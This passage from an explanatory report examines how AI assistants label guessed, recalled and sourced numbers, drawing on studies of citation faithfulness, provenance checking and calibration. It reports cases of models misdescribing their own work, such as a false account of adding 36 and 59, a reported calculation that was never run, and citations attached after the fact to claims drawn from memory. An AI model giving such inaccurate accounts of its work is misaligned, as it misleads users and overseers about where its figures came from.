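where the costs and the kilowatts are per lamp. The assistant looked up the lamp price and the electricity price, but the payback time is still partly a guess, because plausible labour costs put it anywhere from 4.5 to 6.1 years.

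Giving every result the mark of its weakest input is the simplest rule and a safe default, but it can produce needless marks because some inputs hardly affect the result. For example, the number of streetlights doesn't appear in the formula for payback time, because twice as many lamps would double both the cost and the savings. A wrong count would make the total cost wrong but leave the payback time unchanged.

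A better test is to recalculate the result with the doubtful input at each end of its plausible range and see whether the reader's decision could change. The labour guess could change the decision if the council's limit is 5.5 years, but not if it is 10.

This test also identifies inputs that look harmless. A 10% error in the labour cost is $9 out of a total of $290 a lamp, which changes the payback time by about 3%. If the true hours are 10% lower than the assistant assumed, the payback time rises by 11%. The remembered hours therefore need at least as much attention as the made-up labour cost, unless the assistant has good reason to think they are much more accurate. If labour costs $150 and the lamps burn for only 3,000 hours a year, the payback time is 8.1 years.

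The assistant should mark an estimated input where it first appears, and also mark any result that readers will act on or pass on. A mark on the labour cost alone would probably be lost, because the council is much more likely to copy "5.0 years" into its minutes than the labour cost. Intermediate steps don't need a mark. The assistant can cover several results in one sentence, for instance by saying that the total cost and the payback time both depend on the labour guess.

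### Recalled figures

A recalled figure has no citation, but it isn't a guess if the model learned it from its training text. An assistant that treated all recalled figures as estimates would have to mark the number of watts in a kilowatt. If it treated them as quoted, Perplexity's wrong growth rates for 1973 could pass as looked-up facts whenever a model classed them as recalled.

Muehlhauser's list of kinds of support includes a source that the writer can't remember but thought trustworthy at the time, for a claim that should be easy to verify. Muehlhauser suggests saying that you don't recall the source. This works well for a figure that an assistant recalls, but an assistant with a search tool can often verify the figure itself, and should when it can.

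When it can't search, the assistant should consider how widely known the figure is. An example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and a model may give it with or without saying that it is recalling it. The model should admit that it isn't sure of the hash of "gremlin" and recommend a tool. Kalai and colleagues' result on birthdays supports this distinction, because many of the facts that models get wrong occur only once in the training text.

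Common knowledge can also be out of date. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. A model that answers from memory with the 2022 census figure breaks the rule, because a newer figure is available online. Prices, populations and interest rates therefore need a search or a mark, even if the model recalls an earlier figure correctly.

A correctly recalled figure can still be wrong for the case at hand. Four thousand hours a year is reasonable for lamps that burn all night. If this town switches its lights off from midnight to 5 a.m., they burn for only about 2,200 hours, and the payback time rises to 9.3 years. The typical value may be accurate, but applying it to this town is an assumption. The assistant should mention that assumption in the mark, so that the council can correct it from its own lighting schedule.

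The model may also be unable to tell whether it remembered a number or made it up, so the label "from memory" could be false. The assistant can still truthfully write that it has no source for the figure. The council would look for a source whether the figure was recalled or estimated.

### One number from several sources

Sources often disagree, and an assistant may settle on a number that none of them gave. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied how six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, arrive at such numbers. In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave figures for customer retention, return on advertising or disease prevalence. The model then had to give a single estimate.

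The researchers varied how one source presented its figure. Sometimes the source gave only the number, and sometimes it described a plausible method, with or without statistics. In some trials, the statistics were impossible, such as a retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a retention rate of 75%, a sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

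Pradhan and Goley measured the source's influence as (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*), where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the source's figure and *c* is the average of the other figures. A score of 0 means the model gave that average, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. When the source disagreed with all the others, Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

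When the models saw only the one claim and had to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible retention interval in at least 95% of cases, though they rarely caught a subtler flaw in the advertising example. In one trial with the full thread, the other sources put retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still settled on 52% to 55%, which is 82% to 91% of the way from the other sources' figure to the analyst's.

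Telling the models to check whether the statistics were consistent helped only a little. Opus 4.5 became more selective, as its score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones. The other five models discounted both by similar amounts.

A figure that an assistant blends from several sources is an estimate and needs a mark, with the sources' own figures beside it. Otherwise, an assistant could attach four real citations to "about 53%" even though none of them supports that number. A reader who also sees the sources' figures of 82% and 49% will at least ask why the estimate is so close to the lower one.

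A figure drawn from several sources can be computed, quoted or estimated. Suppose an assistant finds three contractors' prices for fitting a lamp: $70, $80 and $150. If it reports the average, $100, and describes it as one, the figure is computed. If it uses $80 and cites the contractor, the figure is quoted, although the answer should mention the other two prices. If it writes $90 because this seems about right, the figure is an estimate, even though the assistant read three real prices first.

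### Estimates behind a citation

An accurately cited figure can still be somebody's guess. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on judgements, in the form of ratings by Anthropic's own models. If an assistant writes "Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research" and links to the post, readers will find the number there, but they will probably assume that someone counted projects or hours. The answer needs to cite the post and mention the ratings.

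Muehlhauser's cost guess could similarly lose its warning when repeated. The sentence "A better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop", with a link to the report, copies the range accurately but omits the warning that the range might be wrong by a factor of ten. That warning is the most important information in the report about the range.

OpenAI's approved answer about Paraguay handles this better, describing the population as "estimated" and explaining that the figure, 6,972,807, is a website's elaboration of United Nations data. The seven digits still make it look like a headcount. The census figure in the rejected answer is about 860,000 lower, and a reader choosing between them would want to know how each was produced.

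The assistant should copy a number's status along with the number, just as an SDMX status code is transferred with a value from one database to another. If the source calls a figure an estimate, a forecast or a provisional value, the answer should too. If the decision depends on the figure, the assistant should also look for the method behind it, since a headline often leaves out a caveat that appears further down the page.

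This can't catch a source that hides its guesses, as Yesilyurt's 50,000 pages of made-up statistics did. But when a source gives no method for an important number, the assistant can say so. "The site doesn't explain how it got this figure" would have been a true and useful warning about any of those pages.

### When to leave the mark out

Some figures are too trivial to mark. If the assistant offers the council "two or three ways to reduce the cost", the reader doesn't need to know where the "two or three" came from. Muehlhauser likewise didn't state the basis for some claims because readers could confirm them with a quick search. OpenAI's 2025 instruction was to omit uncertain details that the answer doesn't need, which is better than marking them because it also shortens the answer.

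Fiction needs no marks either. In the 2025 Spec, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3% from "the Ministry of Finance". OpenAI doesn't count this as lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. But sample figures in a business plan or a draft report should keep their marks, because the user may know that they are placeholders, but an investor who reads the plan later will not.

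A figure needs no mark when the user has asked for a guess. If the council writes, "Roughly what might labour cost? Just guess", the assistant can reply "$90 a lamp" and nothing more. If the assistant finds a contractor's price instead, it should cite the source, because the council would otherwise take the price for a guess. If the council later asks for a budget, the assistant should mark the $90 as a guess there, since the budget's readers won't have seen the original request.

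Users may also ask for no marks at all. The 2025 Spec makes its advice on uncertainty a weak default that context alone can override, but only an explicit instruction can override its rule against lying. A marking rule could use the same two levels. The assistant could leave recalled figures unmarked when the conversation is casual, but leave estimates unmarked only when the user explicitly asks it to.

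The Spec also lets companies that build products on OpenAI's models override both defaults. A marking rule should be stricter with these companies than with users about estimates. Users who turn the marks off know they are missing, but if a company turns them off without telling its users, those users will take the assistant's guesses for facts.

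## Finding out where a figure came from

A rule based on where a figure came from works only if somebody can find that out. The model's own account isn't enough, as its false description of how it added 36 and 59 showed. The best evidence is a record kept outside the model. Where that record doesn't cover a figure, there are other methods. Researchers have altered documents to see whether the answers change, examined models' internal states and searched training data. These methods are harder to use, and most are untested on prices and estimates.

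### Matching figures to the trace

The simplest check is to search the trace for each figure. For the streetlight answer, a program would find the council's 400 streetlights and the two prices. It would also find the savings, the total cost and the payback time if the assistant calculated them with a tool. It wouldn't find the 90 watts, the 4,000 hours, the $90 for labour, the 60% or the 7 out of 10, which all came from the model.

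A missing figure is stronger evidence than a match. If a number appears nowhere in a complete trace, the model must have recalled it, made it up or worked it out without a tool. A complete trace includes web pages, earlier messages, the developer's hidden instructions and anything the product has saved from past conversations. If the council said last week that it had 400 streetlights and the trace starts today, the program will wrongly treat 400 as the model's own figure.

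A match can be a coincidence. The number 90 appears twice in the streetlight answer with different meanings, and the supplier's page might also mention a 90-day guarantee. A program that compares only digits could cite the guarantee as the source for the labour cost, so it also has to compare the unit, the item and the date. This would also help with errors like the 256 shares in Zhu and colleagues' study, where the agent copied a real number but attached it to the wrong owner.

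Arithmetic that the model does without a tool is harder to trace. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing pairs drawn from ten numbers can give up to 225 results, and a round guess can easily match one of them by chance. A developer can avoid this by making the model use a tool for all arithmetic, so that the trace contains the formula as well as the result.

The application should write the trace, because the model may report a calculation it didn't do, as Claude apparently did with the cosine in Anthropic's study. A log of tool calls shows whether a tool ran.

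### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A program that searches for digits after the event has to work out which source each number belongs to. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed that the model should declare the source as it writes, and that an ordinary program should check the declaration. Solatorio works on development data at the World Bank, and the main example is the Philippines' economic growth of 5.7% in 2024. The method has four steps:

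1. The assistant requests data, and the database returns a *structured claim*. This is a record with an identifier, an indicator, a country, a year, a value and a unit, in this case "clm_7ef6, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.7, %".
2. The model writes its answer and puts a tag around each number it took from the database. The tag contains the record's identifier.
3. A program called the verifier looks up the record, converts the two numbers to the same unit and compares them under a policy that the application has chosen.
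4. The display program adds a "verified" badge if the numbers match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears plain.

An application can allow one or more of these policies:

| Policy | What passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value | "5.7%" for 5.7% |
| Rounded | A value that is the same after rounding | "6%" for 5.7%, when rounding to whole numbers |
| Alias | The same value on another accepted scale | "5.7 thousand" for 5,700 |
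| Tolerance with a qualifier | A value within a set margin, with a word such as "about" | "about 5.8%" for 5.7%, with a margin of 0.2 points |

The policy determines what counts as an error. Solatorio gives "6%" as an example of a wrong answer about the Philippines, but the same number gets a badge under whole-number rounding. The rounding test would also let "6.4%" pass, because it rounds both the answer and the database value before comparing them, and 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. Developers should round only the database value and require the answer to match the result.

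Each policy also allows only one kind of change. Solatorio's sample instructions to the model include a GDP of $361,751,145,451.597. Most people would write this as "$361.8 billion", which changes both the scale and the precision, so it fails the exact, rounded and alias tests. "About $361.8 billion" could pass a test that allows a tolerance.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned a growth rate of 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote "5.69%". The display added a warning because the policy required an exact match. The model also wrote that growth was "projected" to be 5.69%, although the data it received did not describe the value as a projection. The verifier could not catch this because it checks only numbers.

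Solatorio proves several properties of the method. A badge appears only if the tagged number matches a record under the chosen policy, so there is no badge if the tag is missing, the identifier is invented or the comparison fails. The model can't produce a badge by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program ignores such text, and a malicious web page can't plant one for the same reason. A stricter policy can remove badges but never add them. Data providers can also sign their records cryptographically, which makes tampering detectable.

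The verifier compares the number with the record named in the tag, but doesn't check that the record fits the sentence. If the model wrote "In 2023, the economy grew by 5.7%" and tagged the 2024 record, the number would still get a badge. The 256 shares would get one too if the tag named the member firm's record. A reader could catch either mistake by opening the badge's details, which describe the record. The verifier also can't detect errors in the database itself.

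The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers, since untagged numbers can't be verified. Solatorio reports "reasonable recall" in early experiments with instructions or light training, but gives no rates.

Of the eleven figures in the streetlight answer, only the two prices could get a badge, and only if they came from a database as records. The other nine would have no badge, so the council couldn't tell the typical hours of use from the invented labour cost, or either of them from its own count of 400 streetlights.

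A developer could close much of this gap by turning the user's figures and the tool's results into records as well. Then only the five figures that came from the model would lack a badge, but the total cost would have a badge even though it includes the labour guess. Since the trace contains the formula, the program could follow each result back to its inputs and mark those that depend on a figure without a record. Solatorio leaves computed figures to future work.

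### Supported and faithful citations

A citation can support a number and still mislead readers about how the assistant got it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, which covers systems that retrieve documents before answering. A *supported citation*, which they call "correct", points to a document that agrees with the claim. It is also a *faithful citation* if the model used that document to produce the claim.

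Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents says that it is Berlin. If the model takes the answer from the document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model generates the answer from its training and then cites a document that matches, the citation is supported but not faithful. The answer looks the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalisation*. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment on trust.

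A supported citation is often enough for a single answer. If the council opens the price list and finds $200, it doesn't matter much whether the model took the price from the list or remembered it. It does matter if the supplier later raises the price to $230, because a model working from memory would keep writing $200 and citing the current list. A reader can check whether a citation is supported, but the system's developer or an auditor should test whether its citations are faithful.

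Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers that had citations, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any supporting facts, and asked the questions again. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. The share was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

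The researchers built the documents to attract false citations, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They do show that a matching phrase can be enough to produce a false citation. A number is even easier to match, since "$200" on a supplier's page could be the price of a lamp, a bracket or a delivery.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore decide whether to cite a document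 in parallel with answering the question, rather than because it got the answer from there.

### Changing the document and asking again

Changing a document is a direct way to find out whether a model used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with numbers. They gave a model a question and five passages, and picked a value that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded most of the unclear cases and any in which the original value also appeared in the question.

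For example, the researchers changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to say it began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered "June 29, 1967". The second answer is wrong even though its citations are faithful, so a faithful citation doesn't guarantee that a figure is true.

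The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. (The "B" in each name stands for billions of parameters.)

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

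The four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages, so a citation didn't indicate which of the two a number came from. The two smallest models rarely or inconsistently followed the citation format for either kind of claim.

The rates depend on how much the researchers changed the values. When they moved a date by only two to five years, instead of the usual 18 to 40, the share of claims from memory fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With changes of 120 to 200 years, the shares rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures whether a model resists implausible evidence, and such resistance is often sensible. The smallest changes are probably closest to ordinary use, where an outdated document is more likely to be off by a few years than by a century.

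An early version of the test also gave inflated results, because the researchers had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the right year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would count its answer as memory. Changing the titles too cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone who repeats the test with a price has to change the price everywhere it appears, including in search snippets and page titles.

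In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value, gave the value from its memory and objected to the source. The smaller models almost never did this. An assistant should do this when a document contradicts its memory, because the reader sees both numbers and where each came from. But the behaviour also suggests that more capable models may recognise the test, which would make its results harder to interpret.

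#### Can a program detect memory without changing the document?

Developers often check citations with an *entailment model*, a program that predicts whether a passage supports a sentence. Abbas and colleagues tested whether one could pick out the claims that came from memory rather than the passages. They measured how often it rated a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, and three other entailment models did little better.

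Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support finds nothing wrong. This explanation fits ordinary use well but can't fully explain their result, because they had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed value for none of the 35 answers that came from memory, compared with 96.5% of those that came from the passages. The entailment model missed the contradiction and even gave the claims from memory slightly higher support scores on average.

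Simply comparing digits would have caught all 35, so a program that checks whether a citation supports a number should include that comparison. It still wouldn't detect numbers recalled from memory in ordinary use, because they usually match the document.

The best detectors ran the model with and without the passages and compared the probabilities it assigned at the disputed number. If the model would have written 1037 anyway, the passages make little difference to those probabilities. The detectors' scores averaged 0.79, ranging from about 0.70 for Llama to 0.88 for the smallest Qwen model. But this approach mainly detects what the model knows, which can differ from what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

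The researchers also specified which number the detector should examine. When it had to search the whole answer for the suspicious number, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Because claims from memory are rare, most of its warnings were false alarms on every model, even at the best setting.

All six models are small by current standards. The values were mostly dates, so the results may not carry over to prices, which a model is less likely to have memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Augenstein's group compared artificial tests with real retrieved documents and found that conflicts between document and memory were rare in the real ones, and that the artificial tests exaggerated how often models reject what they read.

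Developers can still use the method on their own systems, because it needs no access to the model's internals. They could save a copy of the electricity company's page, change $0.16 to $0.18 and ask the question again using that copy. If the assistant still writes $0.16 and cites the page, its citation isn't faithful. But the detector needs the model's token probabilities, which the makers of the leading closed models don't provide in the required form.

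### Reading the model's internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal states. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model was answering from memory or from the text it was given.

The researchers needed examples in which the model could get the answer from only one place. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply them without the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to rely on memory, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them. Then they recorded the model's internal states as it answered.

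The best probes scored between 0.95 and 0.96 on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.65, so wording explained part of the result but not most of it. One of the simpler probes was also between 92% and nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions.

These scores are much higher than those in *Cited but Unused*, but the task was easier. Brink and colleagues trained and scored their probes on cases where only one source was available. An assistant that has opened a price list may also remember the price. When they placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's to 0.54, close to chance. This can easily happen with figures, since a number such as 90 will often appear in an unrelated part of a page.

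A more basic limitation for marking guesses is that the probes were trained to recognise only two sources, the text and the model's memory of a known fact. The researchers also deliberately left out numbers and dates. A probe would have to classify a made-up labour cost as coming from one of the two sources, which would be wrong either way. A developer would need to add a third class for estimates and train the probes on figures, then repeat the work for each new model.

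### Searching the training data

If a model recalled a figure, the figure should be somewhere in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches a model's output against trillions of tokens of training text. It looks for the longest word-for-word matches, then ranks the documents that contain them.

Exact matching works badly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up a matching passage, and OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Figures pose the same difficulty, because a document might contain "ninety dollars per fixture" where the answer has "$90 a lamp". False matches are just as bad a problem, since "$90" alone must appear in a great many documents that have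 nothing to do with streetlights.

In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the public training data of Pythia, a language model, by subject as well as wording. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they looked for documents that contained both the answer and the main names in the question. Another language model judged whether each document answered the question. If none did, they searched again for documents with a similar meaning.

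Searching the training data for a figure is most informative when it finds nothing. If no training document gives a labour cost for changing streetlights, the model's $90 must have been estimated rather than recalled. If a document does give $90, the model may have recalled it or independently estimated the same round number.

Kusuma and colleagues also found a problem with an easier test, which is to ask a question several times and treat changing answers as guesses. The test would catch DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, but it can also flag facts from the training data that the model can't reproduce reliably. When the researchers applied an earlier method that classed a question as unknown unless the model always got it right, 94.7% of the questions classed as unknown had an answer in the training data. Pythia's probabilities for its answers didn't help either,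 as they were nearly the same whether or not the training data contained the answer.

Inconsistent answers are therefore a good reason to doubt a number, but they don't prove that the model was never exposed to it. Consistent answers don't prove much either, because a model might produce the same round guess for a labour cost every time.

Few developers can search training data in this way. Pythia's training data contains 207 billion tokens, and preparing it for the search by meaning took 240 hours on three graphics processors. The training data for the leading commercial models is much larger and isn't public, so only the companies that train them could search it.

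### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model where it got a figure. Researchers have tested small and mid-sized open models on parts of this task, with mixed results.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) showed four models a short document and asked them simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. They then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, and draws on them when it writes later tokens. To find out what the second reply depended on, the researchers could change these stored results between the answer and the question about its source.

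In one experiment, researchers gave a model a document naming Tokyo as the capital of France, and the model answered "Tokyo". They then removed the document's stored results or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. The model still attributed its answer to the document. In another experiment, they took two conversations in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a document that supported the answer and one with an unrelated sentence. When they copied the stored results for the question and answer from one conversation to the other, the model's attribution changed to match the copied results in every case.

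The models were therefore drawing on something left over from producing the answer, not just rereading the document to see whether it agreed. This is encouraging, because a truthful report would need such a record. But the researchers kept only conversations in which the model had already given the expected report, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are accurate. The stored results might also reflect only that a useful document was present, not that the model had used it.

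Other evidence is less favourable. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what 21 open models said about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. They concluded that a model's answers to such questions shouldn't be treated as a measure of what it knows.

A model's reports can also get worse as a conversation continues. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) describes a test of six open models using pairs of words. The researchers supplied both words in some pairs and had the model make up the second word in others. When asked straight away who had supplied the second word, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a whole series of pairs, without feedback, they recognised 38% of their own words and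 attributed the rest to the researchers. They were right about 76% of the words the researchers had supplied. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

If the same thing happens with figures, an assistant that invents a $90 labour cost early in a long conversation may later treat it as the council's own number. The application should therefore record each figure's origin alongside the figure when the model first writes it. When the council asks for a budget an hour later, the application can look up the origin instead of relying on the model's recall.

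No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can tell a number it recalled from one it made up. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models only two possible answers, "context" and "knowledge", so a guess would have counted as knowledge. Ranjan and colleagues tested whether models recognised their own words, but not whether they could tell if those words were facts or made up.

Researchers could run the missing test on a model with public training data. They would ask it for some numbers that appear in the data many times and others that a thorough search fails to find, then ask whether it had remembered or estimated each one. The model would have to estimate any number that wasn't in the data, so it would be wrong if it claimed to remember one.

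Until someone runs such a test, an assistant shouldn't label a figure "from memory" or "my estimate" merely because the model's output describes it that way. It can say that it has no source for the 90 watts, the 4,000 hours or the $90, because the trace contains none. It can also call the $90 an estimate if a search found no labour cost and the application then prompted the model to estimate one, because the trace would contain that instruction.

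## Putting an honest range or probability on a guess

If the assistant labels the $90 labour cost "my estimate", the council knows where the figure came from but not how wrong it could be. The true cost might be $85 or $250. A range such as "$60 to $150" helps, provided true costs usually fall inside the ranges the assistant gives. The 60% chance of paying back within 5.5 years is useful only if the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated.

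The simplest way to get a range or a probability is to ask the model for one, which works with any model and takes one extra request. An application can also ask the same question many times in separate conversations and measure how much the answers vary. With enough access, it can read the model's internal state, using either the probabilities of the next token or a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right. Developers need to check the results of any of these methods against true values.

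### Scoring ranges and probabilities

*Coverage* is the share of ranges that contain the true value:

coverage = (ranges that contain the true value) / (all ranges)

About 90% of a model's 90% ranges should contain the true value. This share is called coverage, and a model can get it right with useless ranges. For ten amounts under $1 million, it could reach 90% coverage by giving nine ranges of $0 to $1 million and a tenth of $1 to $2 that misses.

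The *interval score*, or Winkler score, also takes width into account. For a range from *l* to *u*, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*

where *d* is how far the true value lies outside the range, or 0 if it lies inside. The share of misses that the stated level allows is *α*, so a 90% range has an *α* of 0.1 and each dollar of a miss costs 20 points. Lower scores are better. Here are two possible ranges for the labour cost:

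| 90% range | Score if the true cost is $100 | Score if the true cost is $170 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 to $150 | 90 | 90 + 20 × 20 = 490 |
| $40 to $200 | 160 | 160 |

The narrow range scores better if it contains the true cost and much worse if it doesn't. Raising the upper end by $1 adds one penalty point for width but saves 20 if the true cost is higher still, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of a higher cost is more than 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side. A model can't expect to improve its score by overstating or understating its certainty.

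When a test mixes small and large quantities, the large ones can dominate the average. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking logarithms of all the values first, so the score depends on ratios. If labour costs $170, the narrow range then scores 3.4 and the wide one 1.6.

For probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

(1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 60% in the streetlight answer would score 0.16 if the project pays back in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. So here too, an assistant can expect its best score when it states the probability it believes, which is why developers can also use these scores as training rewards.

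The Brier score measures more than calibration. A model that is always certain and always right scores 0, while a less certain model scores worse even if it is perfectly calibrated. To see whether a model is overconfident, a developer should also compare its average confidence with the share of its answers that are right.

### How often the true value falls inside the range

In the most recent study, *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generated datasets from equations they had chosen, so they knew the exact size of each effect. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote and ran code to estimate these effects and gave a 95% range for each. Only 39% of the 2,231 ranges contained the true effect. That share was 79% when the data recorded every variable directly and 29% when the measurements were noisiest.

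In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow. Half of those ranges would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. The models had nearly always computed them with standard statistical methods, which typically allow for chance variation in a sample but not for faulty measurements. In one task with noisy data, Fable 5.1 estimated an effect of about −0.017, with a range of −0.048 to 0.013, when the true effect was −0.121. A calculated range therefore needs checking as much as one the model made up.

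Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models to forecast 1,000 numbers from the news, such as the 2025 silver supply shortfall. The models could search about 320,000 articles from before the events. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its 90% ranges containing the true value, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Large quantities were the hardest. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the value more than 80% of the time, but for values above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time.

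Coverage was even lower when the prompt didn't name a confidence level, falling from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. An application should therefore ask for a 90% range rather than just "a range". This needn't conflict with OpenAI's 2025 advice against volunteering percentages, because the application can name the level in its request to the model. Asking for a higher level than necessary doesn't fix low coverage. When the target rose from 80% to 95%, three models widened their ranges, but their coverage missed the new target by more than it had missed the old one.

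*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to guessing the labour cost, because the models had no published value to recall. The researchers calculated 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs from raw data, choosing ones that don't appear verbatim in published sources. They asked eleven models to estimate each statistic and give a 95% range. Depending on the model, the ranges contained the calculated value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

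The wording of the questions may explain part of this shortfall. One asked what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious and requested a "95% confidence interval". To a statistician, that term usually describes the sampling error of a survey, which can be tiny even when the model's guess is poor. An application can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

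More reasoning and web searches don't reliably help. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% with more reasoning, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Searching generally improved the news forecasts, especially for weaker models, but it made the population estimates worse overall. The population result comes from a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, so developers should test both reasoning and search on their own questions.

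The oldest of these tests suggests that some models hardly respond to the level requested. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues used questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer was a power of ten. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave 99% ranges that contained the right power only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities of the answer's first token, adding the most likely powers of ten until they reached the requested level:

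| Level requested | Coverage when the model stated a range | Coverage using token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities gave better coverage at every confidence level, but at 90% the interval score got worse because the extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses. The method suits powers of ten better than prices, which often take several tokens to write.

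These percentages can't rank the models across studies, because the tasks were so different. But in all four studies, every model's ranges contained the true answer less often than they were supposed to. Unless a developer has measured otherwise, a range that an assistant calls "90%" will probably miss the true answer far more than one time in ten.

### Asking more than once

Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer from a model reflects only part of the spread of possible values. A "99%" range would then cover most of that part, which would explain why it is barely wider than a "90%" one. If the part varies at random between answers, combining many answers can recover the full spread. For a 90% range, the application would ask the model for a range many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The researchers prove that this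 converges on the right range if their assumption holds, but the assumption is only a hypothesis.

Running a model repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. In *CausalDS*, the models' point estimates hardly changed over three runs, so their spread would have suggested almost no uncertainty, even though many of the models' ranges missed the true value.

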